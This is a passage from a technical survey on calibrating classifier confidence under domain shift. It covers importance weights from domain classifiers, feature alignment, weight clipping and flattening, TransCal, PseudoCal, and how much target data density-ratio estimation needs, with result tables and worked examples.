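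The correction for unreliable rules also reduced the error in simulations, but it would not help with the 80% flag. Half of the flagged source questions are hard, with a weight of 4, and half are easy, with a weight of 0.25. Even with the exact error rates, each flagged question gets the average weight, 2.13, as before.

On text, Chen and colleagues used the weights to estimate a model's accuracy on the target. The table gives the average error of the estimate in percentage points:

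| Task | No weights | Domain classifier on rich features | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, with a different mix of identity groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Inference between sentences, three classes | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Inference between sentences, two classes | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

In the first task, the slices were eight labels for the identity groups that a comment mentions. Both methods worked well, and replacing the labels with keyword rules, such as "man" or "men" for male, did not worsen the results. In the other two rows, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The source, SNLI, has a single genre of text, while the target, MNLI, has many. The slices used only the model's predicted class and the entropy of its output, a measure of its uncertainty. Averages over eight models are imprecise, but the largest errors differ clearly. With three classes,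 they were 17.9 points for the domain classifier and 5.9 for Mandoline.

A harder test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. In SNLI, the second sentence of such a pair almost always follows from the first, but in HANS it does so only half the time. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the source to give it a few relevant examples. A single slice for word overlap left an error of 16.9 points, and adding slices for negation, sentence structure and model entropy reduced it to 5.9. A domain classifier based on the language model BERT reduced the error to 1.2 because it picked out the added HANS examples perfectly, and using its output as one more slice gave 0.6. Rich features that separate the domains almost perfectly can therefore be useful if the source examples on the target's side of the boundary are representative and numerous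 enough.

These results do not carry over directly to the temperature. A model trained on film reviews lost up to 23 points of accuracy on Twitter messages, and slices based on entropy alone predicted its accuracy there with an average error of 4.7 points. Such slices work for accuracy because they reflect the larger share of uncertain answers in the target. If the model is well calibrated on the source at every level of confidence, giving more weight to uncertain answers lowers the accuracy estimate but leaves the temperature at 1. Slices for calibration should therefore also describe the input, especially anything that makes the model wrong more often at a given confidence.

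### Features trained to hide the domain

One can train a network to produce features that overlap across domains instead of choosing features by hand. Park and colleagues do this because their bound requires a limit on the density ratio. They add a new feature layer on top of an existing classifier's hidden layer and train it together with a label predictor and a domain classifier that both use its output. The feature layer's training is *adversarial*, meaning that it learns to help the label predictor and make the domain classifier fail. They then freeze the features, train a fresh domain classifier on them to obtain the weights, and fit the temperature.

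This changes more than the weights. The original classifier still chooses the answer, but the confidence in it now comes from the new label predictor. Park and colleagues tested the method on three collections of digits (MNIST and USPS are handwritten, SVHN consists of photographed house numbers) and on pictures of office objects taken with a DSLR camera or from Amazon. The table gives the ECE on the target in percent, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

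| Source → target | No scaling | Temperature | With weights | With weights and feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 ± 1.8 | 10.6 ± 4.7 |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 ± 1.4 | 10.9 ± 1.5 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 ± 0.5 | 21.6 ± 5.4 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 ± 9.0 | 8.6 ± 5.6 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 ± 0.0 | 21.3 ± 2.8 |

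Weights without feature learning worked very well in the first row but made calibration worse in the second and fourth. Adding feature learning removed these failures but made the first-row result slightly worse. Park and colleagues suggest that the shift from USPS to MNIST is small enough for weights alone to work, although the classifier got 47% of the target digits wrong.

The weights do not explain all of the improvement. From DSLR to Amazon, feature learning without weights had an ECE of 21.4%, almost the same as with them. The plain temperature was probably so poor there because the validation set had only 74 images, and getting nearly all of them right pushes a model towards full confidence. From USPS to MNIST the weights did matter, since feature learning without them gave an ECE of 17.1%.

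The spread between runs is large enough to change some conclusions. From MNIST to SVHN, the full method beat the plain temperature by an average of 1.7 points, about one standard error. Every run used the same data, and Park and colleagues attribute the variation to the domain classifier. The weights of the 15 source examples with the largest average weights varied more between runs when the target was USPS than when it was SVHN, but the ECE varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points instead of 5.6. They attribute this to the fact that many MNIST digits resemble USPS digits, so errors in the weights average out, whereas only a few resemble house numbers. The stability of the temperature is therefore more informative than that of the weights, and it is easy to check by retraining the domain classifier with several random seeds.

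Pampari and Ermon also estimate weights on features that make the domains more alike, arguing that this reduces the variance and makes overlap more plausible. They concede that weights estimated this way can reduce the bias of the unweighted fit but may not eliminate it. Their mixed Office-Home results came from features of this kind.

### When alignment destroys the signal

If the features contain no information about the domain, every density ratio is 1 and weighting has no effect. In the example with easy and hard questions, the domains differ only in difficulty, so such features can't contain information about difficulty either. The temperature would then be 1.21, even though the domain classifier's AUROC of 0.5 makes it seem that there is no shift left to correct.

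*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment is misleading. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that range. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. Adding 1 to source inputs and subtracting 1 from target inputs aligns the two domains perfectly between 0 and 1. But any rule that uses the aligned number is wrong on the target exactly where it is right on the source, so a rule that is right on 95% of source inputs is right on only 5% of target inputs. If that rule has the same confidence everywhere, the fitted temperature sets its confidence to 95%.

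Covariate shift can fail on the features even if it holds on the inputs, a problem that Tasche described for summaries of the input. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) points out that only invertible features, from which one can reconstruct the input, rule this out in general. But invertible features cannot improve overlap.

The danger is greater when the labels differ in frequency. For two classes and labels that the input fully determines, Zhao and colleagues prove that the error rates $e$ of any classifier built on the features satisfy

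$$e_{\text{src}} + e_{\text{tgt}} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,(d_{\text{labels}} - d_{\text{features}})^2,$$

provided that $d_{\text{labels}}$ is at least as large as $d_{\text{features}}$. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which measure how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. If 20% of source labels and 80% of target labels are positive and the features are perfectly aligned, the two error rates add up to at least 14%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that aligning the features while minimising source error is fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ. The bound concerns accuracy, so a classifier could satisfy it and still be calibrated, but only if its confidence reflected the extra errors, and the source labels do not show them.

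Experiments support this concern. When Zhao and colleagues trained aligned features on digits, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. Johansson and colleagues removed some digits from the target but left the source unchanged, so every target input was still possible in the source. Aligned training got steadily worse as they removed more digits.

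One defence of alignment is that weighting the original inputs would also fail in the number-line example, because there is no overlap to begin with. Alignment can also work well in practice. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies that transferred a classifier from plain digits to digits printed over colour photographs, two sets of images that do not overlap at all. Accuracy was above 55% with source training alone, above 80% with unlabelled target images, and above 95% with training on target labels. The aligned features must have kept much of the information that identifies a digit.

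Johansson and colleagues reach the more moderate conclusion that the source has to *cover* the target in feature space, but the two distributions need not be equal, because importance weights can correct the remaining difference. They bound the target loss by the sum of the weighted source loss, a penalty for target inputs in regions where the source has little data, and a term for information that the features lose. One can estimate the first two terms from the available data, but not the third. They therefore suggest penalising the feature network only where coverage is poor, and training it to reconstruct its inputs so that it discards less information. They conjecture, but have not proved, that nearly invertible features keep the third term small.

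## Clipping, flattening and reducing the variance of the weights

When a few examples carry most of the weight, one can make the weights more equal before fitting the temperature. The fit then varies less from sample to sample, but the changed weights no longer describe the target, so the temperature is biased. In the example with 80 easy and 20 hard questions, every such change pulls the temperature back towards the source value of 1.21:

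| Method | Weights of easy and hard questions | Temperature | Effective size of 100 labels | Log loss on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 and 1 | 1.21 | 100 | 0.738 |
| Power of 0.5 | 0.5 and 2 | 1.82 | 64 | 0.661 |
| Clipping at 2 | 0.25 and 2 | 2.36 | 42 | 0.645 |
| Relative ratio, α = 0.1 | 0.27 and 3.08 | 2.69 | 35 | 0.642 |
| Full weights | 0.25 and 4 | 3.02 | 31 | 0.641 |

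The last column gives the loss at exactly the listed temperature. It therefore includes the bias, but not the noise of a real sample.

### Normalising and clipping

Normalising the weights (dividing them by their sum) does not change the fitted temperature, but it improves estimates of the target loss or accuracy. The number of hard questions in a random sample of 100 varies, and the average weight varies with it. Normalisation reduces the standard error of the weighted estimate of target accuracy from 0.124 to 0.089 and adds a bias of only about 0.002.

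Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. If the source and target are normal distributions with unit variance and means two standard deviations apart, clipping the density ratio at 10 affects only 1.6% of source examples but raises the effective sample size from 1.8% of the sample to 15%. However, it also removes 28% of the total weight, all of it from the inputs most typical of the target.

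No fixed threshold suits every task, so some users clip at a quantile of the weights instead. Quantile clipping can work worse when the important inputs are rare. The tax questions have a weight of 100 each but make up one in 1,000 source questions. Clipping at the 99th percentile lowers their weight to 0.9, which is the weight of every other question, so the method becomes ordinary temperature scaling.

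### Raising the weights to a power

Flattening raises every weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights of 0.25 and 4 become 0.5 and 2, so the 80 easy questions have a total weight of 40, as do the 20 hard ones. The weighted accuracy is 0.75, and solving $2/T = \log 3$ gives a temperature of 1.82. The effective sample size is $80^2/(80 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 4) = 64$.

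The flattened weights describe a domain between the source and the target, with a density proportional to

$$p_{\text{src}}(x)^{1-\lambda}\; p_{\text{tgt}}(x)^{\lambda}.$$

For the two normal distributions, raising the weights to the power $\lambda$ makes the weighted source a normal distribution whose mean is a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the source mean to the target mean. The effective sample size grows from $n e^{-D^2}$ to $n e^{-\lambda^2 D^2}$, where $D$ is the distance between the means. At $D = 2$, a power of 0.5 raises it from 1.8% of the sample to 37%, but the temperature is then fitted to a distribution halfway between the source and the target.

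In the example, raising the weights to the power 0.5 removes about four fifths of the avoidable loss and narrows the likely range of the temperature. But by a rough calculation, the full weights have a lower expected loss than the flattened ones once there are more than about 30 labelled questions. Flattening *exact* weights therefore helps only when there are very few labels or the weights are much more uneven than 0.25 and 4.

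The case for flattening is stronger when the weights are estimated, because flattening them has the same effect as temperature scaling of the domain classifier and can correct its overconfidence. One sensible way to choose the power is therefore to minimize the domain classifier's held-out log loss. Fitting the calibration temperature at several powers is also useful. If the temperature hardly changes as the power goes from 0 to 1, the choice of power doesn't matter, but if it rises from 1.21 to 3.02, the result depends on how far one trusts the weights.

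### Relative ratios and Pareto smoothing

The relative density ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of the two domains, can also serve as a weight without conversion back into an ordinary ratio. If the target's share $\alpha$ of the mixture is small, small ratios hardly change, and large ones shrink smoothly to values below $1/\alpha$ instead of being cut off at a threshold. Using the relative ratio also limits the effect of errors in the domain classifier. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a true ratio of 99, an error of 0.001 in the classifier's output changes the ordinary ratio by about 10 but the relative ratio by only 0.002.

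Pareto smoothing changes only the largest weights, typically at most the top fifth. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for upper tails, to these weights and replaces each with the value the fitted distribution predicts for its rank. The largest weight varies most from sample to sample, and its replacement depends partly on the other large weights.

The fitted shape parameter $k$ helps identify unreliable estimates. A tail with shape $k$ has finite moments only below order $1/k$, so the average squared weight is infinite if $k$ is above 0.5. A common rule of thumb is to distrust estimates with $k$ above 0.7. For the two normal distributions with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 10, $k$ is 0.99. But smoothing cannot make up for missing data, because if no source example resembles part of the target, there is no large weight to smooth.

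These remedies have had little testing in calibration. Pampari and Ermon suggest clipping and flattening for poor weights but leave tests of both to future work. Flattening has since been tested more thoroughly as part of a larger method.

### TransCal

*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) combines flattening with another way to reduce variance. Its method, TransCal, is for models trained by *domain adaptation*, which uses labelled source images and unlabelled target images together to improve accuracy on the target. The paper reports that adaptation improved accuracy but made calibration worse.

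They train the model on 80% of the source images and keep 20% for calibration. A logistic regression on the model's features serves as the domain classifier and supplies an estimated ratio $\hat w(x)$. TransCal then searches for the temperature and the power that together minimise a weighted ECE:

$$\min_{T,\,\lambda}\; E_{\text{src}}\bigl[\,\hat w(x)^{\lambda}\,\mathcal L_{\text{ECE}}(x, y; T)\,\bigr], \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

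Wang and colleagues prefer ECE because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, and because log loss can overemphasise very small probabilities. They justify the power with the same kind of bound as Park and colleagues, in which the error of the weights can grow with the fourth power of the largest ratio. They argue that normalising does not stop a few large weights from dominating and that a clipping threshold is hard to set in advance, so they use the optimisation to determine how much to flatten the weights.

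The second ingredient is a pair of *control variates*. A control variate is a quantity that one can compute from the sample and whose true average is already known. Suppose the average weight in a sample is 1.2, although its true average is 1. The sample has too much weight on target-like examples, and if the model does badly on those, the estimated loss is probably too high as well. For an estimate $u$ and a control variate $t$ with known average $\tau$, the corrected estimate is

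$$u^* = u - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u,t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t)}\,(t-\tau).$$

If $u$ and $t$ have correlation $\rho$, the correction multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, so a correlation of 0.8 removes 64% of it.

TransCal's first control variate is the average weight, whose true value is assumed to be 1. The second is the model's accuracy on the source, which should equal its average confidence if the model is calibrated there. TransCal applies the two corrections one after the other. In a test with art as the source and product pictures as the target, they reduced the standard deviation of the ECE from 2.5 to 0.8 points, but the average ECE fell only from 12.1% to 11.4%. The first control variate alone lowered the average further, to 9.6%.

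### Problems with TransCal's reasoning

The formula for the weighted ECE treats ECE as an average of losses on single examples, which it is not. A valid version applies the weights inside each bin, before taking the absolute value:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{b}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in b} w_i\,(r_i - \hat p_i)\Bigr|,$$

where $r_i$ and $\hat p_i$ are the outcome and the confidence, as in the Brier score. In a large sample, this approaches the target ECE if the weights are right. In a small one it tends to be too high, because noise in different bins cannot cancel.

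The chosen temperature depends heavily on where the weights are applied. The easy and hard questions all have the same confidence, so they share one bin. The valid version weights the questions when computing the gap in each bin, and it is zero at the correct temperature of 3.02. Computing each bin's gap without weights and then weighting the bins puts the minimum at the source temperature of 1.21. Weighting each question's own gap $|r_i - \hat p_i|$ gives an average of $0.66(1-p) + 0.34p$ at confidence $p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$, so the temperature goes to zero.

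The power causes a second problem, because flattened weights no longer average 1. In the example their average is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.8$, so the first control variate makes a correction that does not disappear with more data. This correction can help. In an estimate of the model's error rate on the target, which is 34%, the flattened weights would give 20% and the correction would raise this to 30%. But the control variate then changes the average of the estimate as well as its variance. Dividing the flattened weights by their mean would make them average 1, leaving the first control variate with nothing to correct.

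The second control variate has a similar weakness because it assumes the model is calibrated on the source. In the example, source accuracy is 0.84 and raw confidence is 0.88. At the temperature that suits the target, confidence on the source is 0.66, so the assumption fails most clearly at the temperature the search should find.

The most serious problem is that TransCal chooses the power by minimising the error estimate itself. Unlike the temperature, the power doesn't change the model's predictions, only how their error is estimated, so a lower estimate doesn't show that the power is better. In the example, every power from 0 to 1 gives an estimated error of zero with the valid version of the weighted ECE, each at its own temperature between 1.21 and 3.02, so minimising the estimate can't identify the right power.

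The bound also doesn't show that flattening reduces bias. Its derivation limits both the true ratio and the estimated one, but flattening raises only the estimated ratios to a power, so it shrinks only those. If the weights are already exact, flattening adds bias. It reduces bias when the estimated ratios are exaggerated, which depends on the domain classifier and not on the ECE.

### Image results for TransCal

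A method with a weak justification may still work. The main test of Wang and colleagues uses Office-Home, the collection of everyday objects in four styles, and a model adapted with CDAN, a method that trains features to hide the domain. The table gives the average ECE on the target:

| | Published average | Average over all 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 26.8% | 27.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 16.8% | 18.1% |
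| Weighting method of Park and colleagues | 19.8% | 21.1% |
| TransCal with the power only | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| TransCal with the control variates only | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| TransCal | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Fitted on target labels | 6.2% | 6.2% |

The published averages cover nine columns, and some of the last three do not match the detailed results for the same tasks. The right-hand column averages the detailed results for all 12 tasks. This keeps the methods in the same order but reduces TransCal's lead over temperature scaling from 3.3 points to 2.5. TransCal did better than temperature scaling on eight tasks and worse on four. Using the power alone did worse than temperature scaling, so the control variates appear to account for most of the gain.

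TransCal's advantage was larger in other experiments. For one model adapted from computer-generated images to photographs, ECE was 23.2% with temperature scaling, 7.8% with TransCal and 1.8% with target labels. TransCal also did better on average on product reviews.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, retested both weighting methods while developing a rival. DomainNet, in the first two rows, is a larger collection of pictures in several styles, and BNM and ATDOC are two other adaptation methods. The figures are average ECE on the target:

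| Images and adaptation method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Park and colleagues | TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, BNM | 24.3% | 15.6% | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| DomainNet, ATDOC | 8.2% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 23.5% |
| Office-Home, CDAN | 14.6% | 7.9% | 19.3% | 11.3% |

TransCal worked very well in the first row but made calibration almost three times as bad in the second. The last row uses the same images and adaptation method as the original test, but TransCal did worse than temperature scaling. One difference is the uncalibrated ECE, which was 14.6% in this test, 27.9% in the original and 10.3% in the experiments of Pampari and Ermon, who also used CDAN. TransCal may simply lower confidence a lot, which would help a badly overconfident model and harm one that needs only a small correction. On two other image collections, TransCal had a lower average ECE over six adaptation methods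 than temperature scaling, with 7.0% against 10.3% on one and 7.2% against 12.7% on the other.

### Methods that need no density ratio

*Pseudo-Calibration* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes PseudoCal, which uses only the model and unlabelled target inputs. PseudoCal blends pairs of target images that the model classifies differently, for instance 65% of an image classified as a cup and 35% of one classified as a lamp, and labels the blend "cup". The blend counts as correctly classified if the model still predicts "cup". PseudoCal then fits an ordinary temperature on the blends. The idea is that images near the boundary between two classes are more often misclassified, and blending changes their predicted class more easily, so errors on the blends resemble errors on the real images. This fails if the model makes mistakes that blending doesn't change. Text is also harder to blend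 than pixels, so one would probably have to mix embeddings instead.

Another approach starts from an estimate of the model's accuracy on the target. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, choose the calibration that brings confidence on the target closest to this estimate, and report significantly better results than with importance weighting. Similarly, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) multiplies the source accuracy in each confidence bin by the ratio of estimated target accuracy to source accuracy. With a correct estimate of 0.66, this would give the right temperature in the example. The method needs the ratio to be similar in every bin. It also needs a good accuracy estimate, which again requires some assumption about how the domains differ.

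The expectation consistency loss of Dong and colleagues retrains the model instead of adjusting its output. At each level of confidence, it compares the two domains' averages of $\hat a(x)$, an extra classifier's estimate of the probability that the model's answer is correct:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b^{\text{tgt}}}{n^{\text{tgt}}}\;\Bigl|\,\text{mean}_{\text{src},\,b}(\hat a) - \text{mean}_{\text{tgt},\,b}(\hat a)\Bigr|.$$

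Training minimises this loss together with the ordinary classification loss. In the example, it is |0.84 − 0.66| = 0.18 at every temperature, because all questions share one confidence. Retraining can reduce it to zero by giving easy and hard questions different confidences, which no temperature can do. But retraining requires access to the model's parameters and can change its answers. The loss also relies on $\hat a$ being right for target inputs, although the extra classifier was trained only on source labels.

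Dong and colleagues compared their loss with the other methods on several image collections. In each test, one collection or style was the target and the model trained on the rest. The table gives the average ECE over ten runs:

| Target and model | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, LeNet | 27.7% | 26.9% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
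| USPS digits, LeNet | 22.7% | 21.8% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| SVHN house numbers, LeNet | 61.3% | 63.7% | 52.4% | 21.5% |
| Photographs, ResNet50 | 20.9% | 22.2% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Art, ResNet50 | 31.9% | 17.1% | 7.9% | 7.2% |
| Sketches of 1,000 kinds of object, ViT-L | 53.7% | 32.7% | 15.7% | 12.9% |

On digits, TransCal often barely improves on temperature scaling. It does much better on art and sketches, but PseudoCal beats it in every row without using any source data. The new loss does better still, though its lead over PseudoCal is under one point in four of the six rows, and the people who proposed it ran the tests. Retraining changed accuracy by −1.5 to +2.1 points across the collections. PseudoCal's results are good except on the house numbers, where its ECE is 52.4%, which is expected if the model's mistakes there are confident enough to persist after blending.

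## How much unlabelled target data is needed

The accuracy of the weights depends on how many unlabelled inputs are available, especially from the target, while the accuracy of the temperature, once the weights are fixed, depends on the number of labelled source examples. The number of target inputs needed depends mostly on the features. A few dozen may be enough if one well-chosen attribute describes the shift, while a domain classifier on raw sentence embeddings can need thousands.

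### Two budgets

In the earlier example with 80 easy and 20 hard source questions, if anyone can see which kind a question is, the target data is needed only to estimate the target's share of hard questions, $h$, which is 0.8. With 25 target questions, the estimate of $h$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/25} = 0.08$. The weighted accuracy is $0.9 - 0.3h$, so an error of one standard error in $h$ changes it by only 0.024 and gives a temperature between about 2.6 and 3.6.

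The labels add much more noise than the 25 target questions do. The accuracy on hard questions comes from 20 labels, which give it a standard error of 0.11. Hard questions have 80% of the weight, so this contributes 0.088 to the standard error of the weighted accuracy. The noise from the target questions raises the total to 0.091. Unlimited target questions would lower it only to 0.088.

For $n$ labelled source questions, a fifth of them hard, and $m$ target questions, the variance of the weighted accuracy is about

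$$\frac{0.77}{n} + \frac{0.0144}{m}.$$

Labels and target questions contribute equally to the error when there are about 54 labels for every target question, or about 1,300 labels for 25 target questions. Neither kind of data can replace the other. For example, a firm with 10,000 labels and 25 target questions has a standard error of 0.026, nearly all of it from the target questions, so more labels would hardly help.

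The variance of the model's accuracy across target questions is 0.0144. Since accuracy lies between 0 and 1, this variance is at most 1/4, so a sample of $m$ target inputs contributes at most $0.5/\sqrt m$ to the standard error. That is 0.05 for 100 inputs and 0.025 for 400. The bound holds for any number of kinds of question, as long as we know the kind of each question and the model's accuracy on each kind.

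Target inputs can also show which source examples are worth labelling. Suppose the firm can pay for 100 more labels. If it picks source questions at random, about 20 of them will be hard, and the standard error from the labels falls from 0.088 to 0.062. If it picks only hard ones, the standard error falls to 0.036. (The weights then have to be computed for the new mix of source questions.)

### Why embeddings change the answer

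A linear domain classifier trained on embeddings has to learn which features matter by fitting a coefficient for every dimension. With too few texts, it can separate the domains perfectly by chance.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out when this happens. The result is now known as Cover's theorem and is usually cited from a 1965 paper. If no $d$ of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, and each point is labelled plus or minus, there are $2^N$ possible labellings. Let $C(N,d)$ be the number of these for which some plane through the origin separates the plus points from the minus points.

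Now add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points can be extended with at least one label for the new one. Both labels work exactly when a separating plane can pass through the new point, and requiring this removes one dimension of freedom. Therefore

$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Dividing by $2^N$ shows that the share of separable labellings equals the chance of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. At $N = 2d$ this is exactly one half. The change around that point is abrupt when $d$ is large. For 384-dimensional embeddings, the share is 99.5% for 700 points, 50% for 768, 13% for 800 and 0.2% for 850. (A classifier with an intercept has one extra dimension.)

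If nothing has shifted, "source" and "target" are random labels. A linear classifier will still almost certainly separate 300 texts from each domain, with a chance of failure below one in a hundred billion. Its AUROC on these texts is then 1.0, even though the correct weight for every text is 1. Correlation between the features does not prevent this, because the theorem requires only linear independence. The classifier can use a direction in which the texts hardly vary as well as any other, provided its coefficients can be large.

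Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some planes that separate the training points put it on the plus side and others put it on the minus side. In high dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous when $N$ is below $2d$. Above that, the ambiguous share for a randomly chosen separable labelling is about $1/(N/d - 1)$, which is still one ninth at ten points per dimension. Scoring held-out source texts, as in cross-fitting, therefore reveals the problem but does not solve it, because the training texts do not determine which side an ambiguous held-out text belongs on.

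*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) explains that an unregularised logistic regression has finite coefficients only if the two classes overlap. If a plane separates them, the loss keeps falling as the coefficients grow, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the weights of the source texts used in training approach zero. For normally distributed features, the paper derives the ratio of dimensions to texts above which the coefficients are no longer finite. This limit is 0.5 when the classes are equal in size and have the same feature distribution, as in Cover's theorem, and lower when their distributions differ.

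Unequal classes also lower the maximum ratio of dimensions to texts at which the domain classifier has a finite fit. If 90% of the texts come from one domain, the limit is 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 points, a finite fit always existed below 0.24 and never above 0.28. With 384 dimensions, the limit corresponds to about 1,500 texts in total, compared with 768 for equal classes. But if the target is the smaller class, only 150 of the 1,500 have to come from it, compared with 384 of the 768. Extra source texts, which are often free, can therefore partly make up for a shortage of target texts.

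The minimum number of texts that gives the domain classifier a finite fit is not enough for good weights. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* describes corrections that the coefficients need, even when a finite fit exists, if the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of texts.

These results are a reason for caution about Afrin and Shihab's domain classifier. Its median AUROC was 1.0, which they interpret as a sign that source and target texts hardly overlap. But they had only 40 texts to train it on, and they do not say whether they measured the AUROC on held-out texts. With so few texts and so many word features, a perfect score on the training texts would be likely even without a shift.

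### Held-out evaluation, regularisation and fewer dimensions

Testing the domain classifier on held-out texts can distinguish a real shift from a chance separation. If nothing has shifted, the expected AUROC on these texts is 0.5, regardless of the training AUROC. The held-out set must be large enough to make this distinction. With 60 texts from each domain, the AUROC of a classifier that is no better than chance has a standard error of about 0.05, so an AUROC of 0.55 is little evidence of a shift.

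Regularisation penalises large coefficients and so keeps the weights finite. If no feature predicts the domain of new texts, choosing the penalty by held-out log loss tends to select a heavy penalty and weights close to 1, which is correct. When data are scarce, however, the penalty also makes the classifier underestimate a real shift, which pulls the temperature back towards its source value. The training AUROC remains unreliable even with regularisation, because a classifier can rank its training texts perfectly while all its probabilities stay close to one half.

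Reducing the number of dimensions attacks the cause. A simple calculation shows by how much. Assume normally distributed features, no shift and a logistic regression without a penalty. In a large sample, the logarithm of the estimated weight then varies from text to text with a variance of about

$$d\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{src}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{tgt}}}\right),$$

although it should be zero everywhere. If $v$ is this variance, the noise reduces the effective sample size to a fraction $e^{-v}$ of the labels. With 300 target texts and any number of source texts, that leaves at best 28% for 384 features and 94% for 20 features.

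Keeping the loss to 5% takes about 20 target texts per feature when source texts are plentiful. That is about 7,500 texts for a 384-dimensional embedding, 400 for 20 features and 100 for five. If there are equal numbers of source and target texts, each domain needs twice as many. These figures are closer to a minimum than to a recommendation, because they describe a favourable case in which nothing has shifted and a logistic regression therefore has the right form.

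The standard way to reduce 384 features to 20 is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the pooled texts vary most. It needs no labels, but those directions may have little to do with how often the model is wrong. A prognostic score would keep the relevant information in a single feature.

### How fast the estimate improves

The amount of data needed grows far more steeply with the dimension $d$ when the estimator doesn't assume a particular form for the ratio, whereas logistic regression does assume one. Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, study an estimator whose simplest version takes the share of target inputs within a distance $b$ of $x$ and divides it by the same share for source inputs. Reducing $b$ blurs the ratio less but leaves fewer inputs to count, because the number within that distance shrinks in proportion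 to $b^d$. If texts were spread evenly through a 384-dimensional ball, a ball with the same centre and 90% of the radius would contain fewer than one in $10^{17}$ of them.

Let $\beta$ measure the smoothness of the ratio. For $\beta = 1$ the ratio changes at most in proportion to distance, and for $\beta = 2$ the same is true of its slope. The squared error from blurring is of order $b^{2\beta}$, and the variance is of order $1/(n b^d)$, where $n$ is the size of the *smaller* of the two samples. The best compromise gives a mean squared error of order

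$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

Holzmann and Meister prove this rate for their estimator and show that it is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better rate in the worst case. The table shows by what factor the smaller sample must grow to halve the typical error, that is, the square root of the mean squared error:

| Dimensions | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 128 | 23 |
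| 10 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 20 | 4 million | 4,096 |
| 384 | about 10¹¹⁶ | about 10⁵⁸ |

The smaller sample determines how fast the error falls, so a million source texts cannot make up for having only a few hundred target texts. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) finds a similar limit for single densities, where the error can vanish only if the dimension grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size. For a sample of a million, the natural logarithm is about 14.

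Whether the density ratio is harder to estimate than the densities depends on the assumptions. *Transfer Learning with General Estimating Equations* (2024) calls the ratio the harder problem because it involves two samples, but proves that the best possible convergence rate is the same. Holzmann and Meister assume only that the ratio is smooth, and show that it can then be estimated even when neither density can. This is encouraging for text, where embeddings form irregular clusters by topic. If both domains have the same clusters in different proportions, the ratio may be much smoother than either density.

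Low-dimensional structure also helps. Embeddings with 384 dimensions may effectively vary along far fewer directions, and *Transfer Learning with General Estimating Equations* notes that neural networks can exploit this without knowing the directions in advance. In *Generative Learning With Euler Particle Transport* (2020), the bound for $\beta = 1$ replaces the dimension $d$ with the intrinsic dimension times $\log d$. For $d = 384$ and an intrinsic dimension of 10, this gives about 60, which is much smaller than 384 but still far too large by the standard of the table.

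Liu and colleagues study how many unlabelled inputs kernel regression needs from each domain so that estimating the density ratio does not slow its convergence. When all moments of the ratio are finite, the number of unlabelled inputs must grow at least as fast as the number of labelled ones raised to the power $1 + 1/(2\iota)$, where $\iota$ measures the smoothness of the relative density ratio. Doubling the labels therefore requires four times as many unlabelled inputs in the least smooth case they allow, $\iota = 1/2$, and 2.8 times as many at $\iota = 1$. The dimension does not appear in this rule, but a high dimension makes a given degree of smoothness a stronger assumption.

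All these rates are probably too pessimistic for estimating a temperature. They describe the error of the density ratio at individual inputs, but the temperature depends on weighted averages, in which errors can cancel. If the estimated weights are too high for one hard question and too low for another, the weighted accuracy may still be right. However, regularisation produces errors in the same direction for all hard questions, and these do not cancel.

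### Experiments that vary the amount of target data

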